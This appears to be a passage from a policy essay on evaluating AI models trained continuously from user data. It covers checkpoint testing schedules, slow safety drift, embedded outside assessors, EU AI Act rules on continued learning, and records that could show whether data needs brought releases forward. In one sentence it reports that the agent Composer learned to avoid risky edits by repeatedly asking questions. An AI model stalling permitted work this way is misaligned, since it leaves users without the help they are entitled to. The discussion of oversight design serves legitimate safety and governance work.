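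Many tests can fit into such a schedule. A company can run thousands of short tasks in parallel, try a fixed set of prompt injections and replay recorded requests. Tests that depend on elapsed time are harder to fit in. An agent whose tasks take a day can't finish one before the next checkpoint is due, and human testers looking for unexpected behaviour may need days or weeks. In June 2026, a US executive order called for a framework under which companies could voluntarily give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release (Fortune, 2026), and Composer could go through 144 checkpoints in that time.

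Comparing each checkpoint only with the one before it can miss a slow decline. Suppose models pass about 90% of a safety test with 1,000 items. Chance alone then gives the difference between two scores a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, so nobody would notice a loss of 0.1 points. If every checkpoint lost that much, the total loss after a month of 144 checkpoints would be 14.4 points. A company can catch this by also comparing each checkpoint with a fixed older version. It also has to handle false alarms, because a test that flags 5% of harmless checkpoints would stop about seven a month.

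A workable compromise is to run automated tests on every checkpoint and, once a week or once a month, give one to human testers for a longer examination. Between these examinations, the company limits how far new checkpoints can differ from the last version that passed the full examination. If the testers find a serious fault, the company goes back to that version.

OpenAI has given independent testers access to early checkpoints, and it plans to let outside groups assess models during training as well as before launch. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company had named no partner and set no terms of access. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced arrangements with the research groups Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce that include work on OpenAI's premises. Assessors inside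 a company with a live loop could examine the loop's reward and the company's rules for releasing checkpoints, which affect every later version.

### The European rule on continued learning

Under the EU's AI Act, one assessment can also cover later versions of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit. The provider must show that the system meets strict requirements before selling it, and again after a substantial modification. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn after release don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documentation for the first assessment.

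Article 15 also requires providers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs. A recruitment agent could have this problem if it showed managers mostly one kind of applicant and then learned from the managers' choices.

It isn't clear how a live loop would qualify for the exception. A provider can specify the reward, the tests and the acceptable range of performance in advance, but it can't list everything the model will learn from users. If a recruitment agent began to avoid difficult decisions by repeatedly asking questions, as Composer did with risky edits, the provider probably wouldn't have described that change in advance.

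Most coding agents aren't high-risk systems under the EU AI Act. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, and European Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat a model as the same model when its provider trains it further. A provider that updates its model every five hours therefore isn't releasing a legally new model each time, but if the model is powerful enough, the provider must keep assessing and reducing serious risks.

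### Records that would settle the question

Whether data changed a release date depends on what the company would have done without it. The most useful records are therefore those that staff wrote before the decision:

- successive launch plans, with the reason for each change of date;
- test results at the time of release, including any tests that the company shortened or skipped;
- forecasts of how much user data the launch would bring and what it would be worth;
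- records of when the company first trained on the data, since a company that left it unused for a year probably didn't release early to get it.

The assessors working inside OpenAI might be able to see such records, but OpenAI describes their task as evaluating alignment, safeguards and monitoring, which doesn't clearly include the reasons for a launch date.

Researchers could also compare personal plans, which often let the company train on user sessions, with business contracts, which often forbid it. If the need for data brings releases forward, agents should reach personal accounts sooner and with more known faults. Operator and Claude for Chrome did go to individual subscribers first, but businesses also tend to demand more reliability, which could explain the pattern instead. A change in the rules would provide a better test. If a company lost the right to train on its users' sessions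 and then began to test new agents for longer, while competition stayed the same, the need for data had probably been bringing its releases forward.
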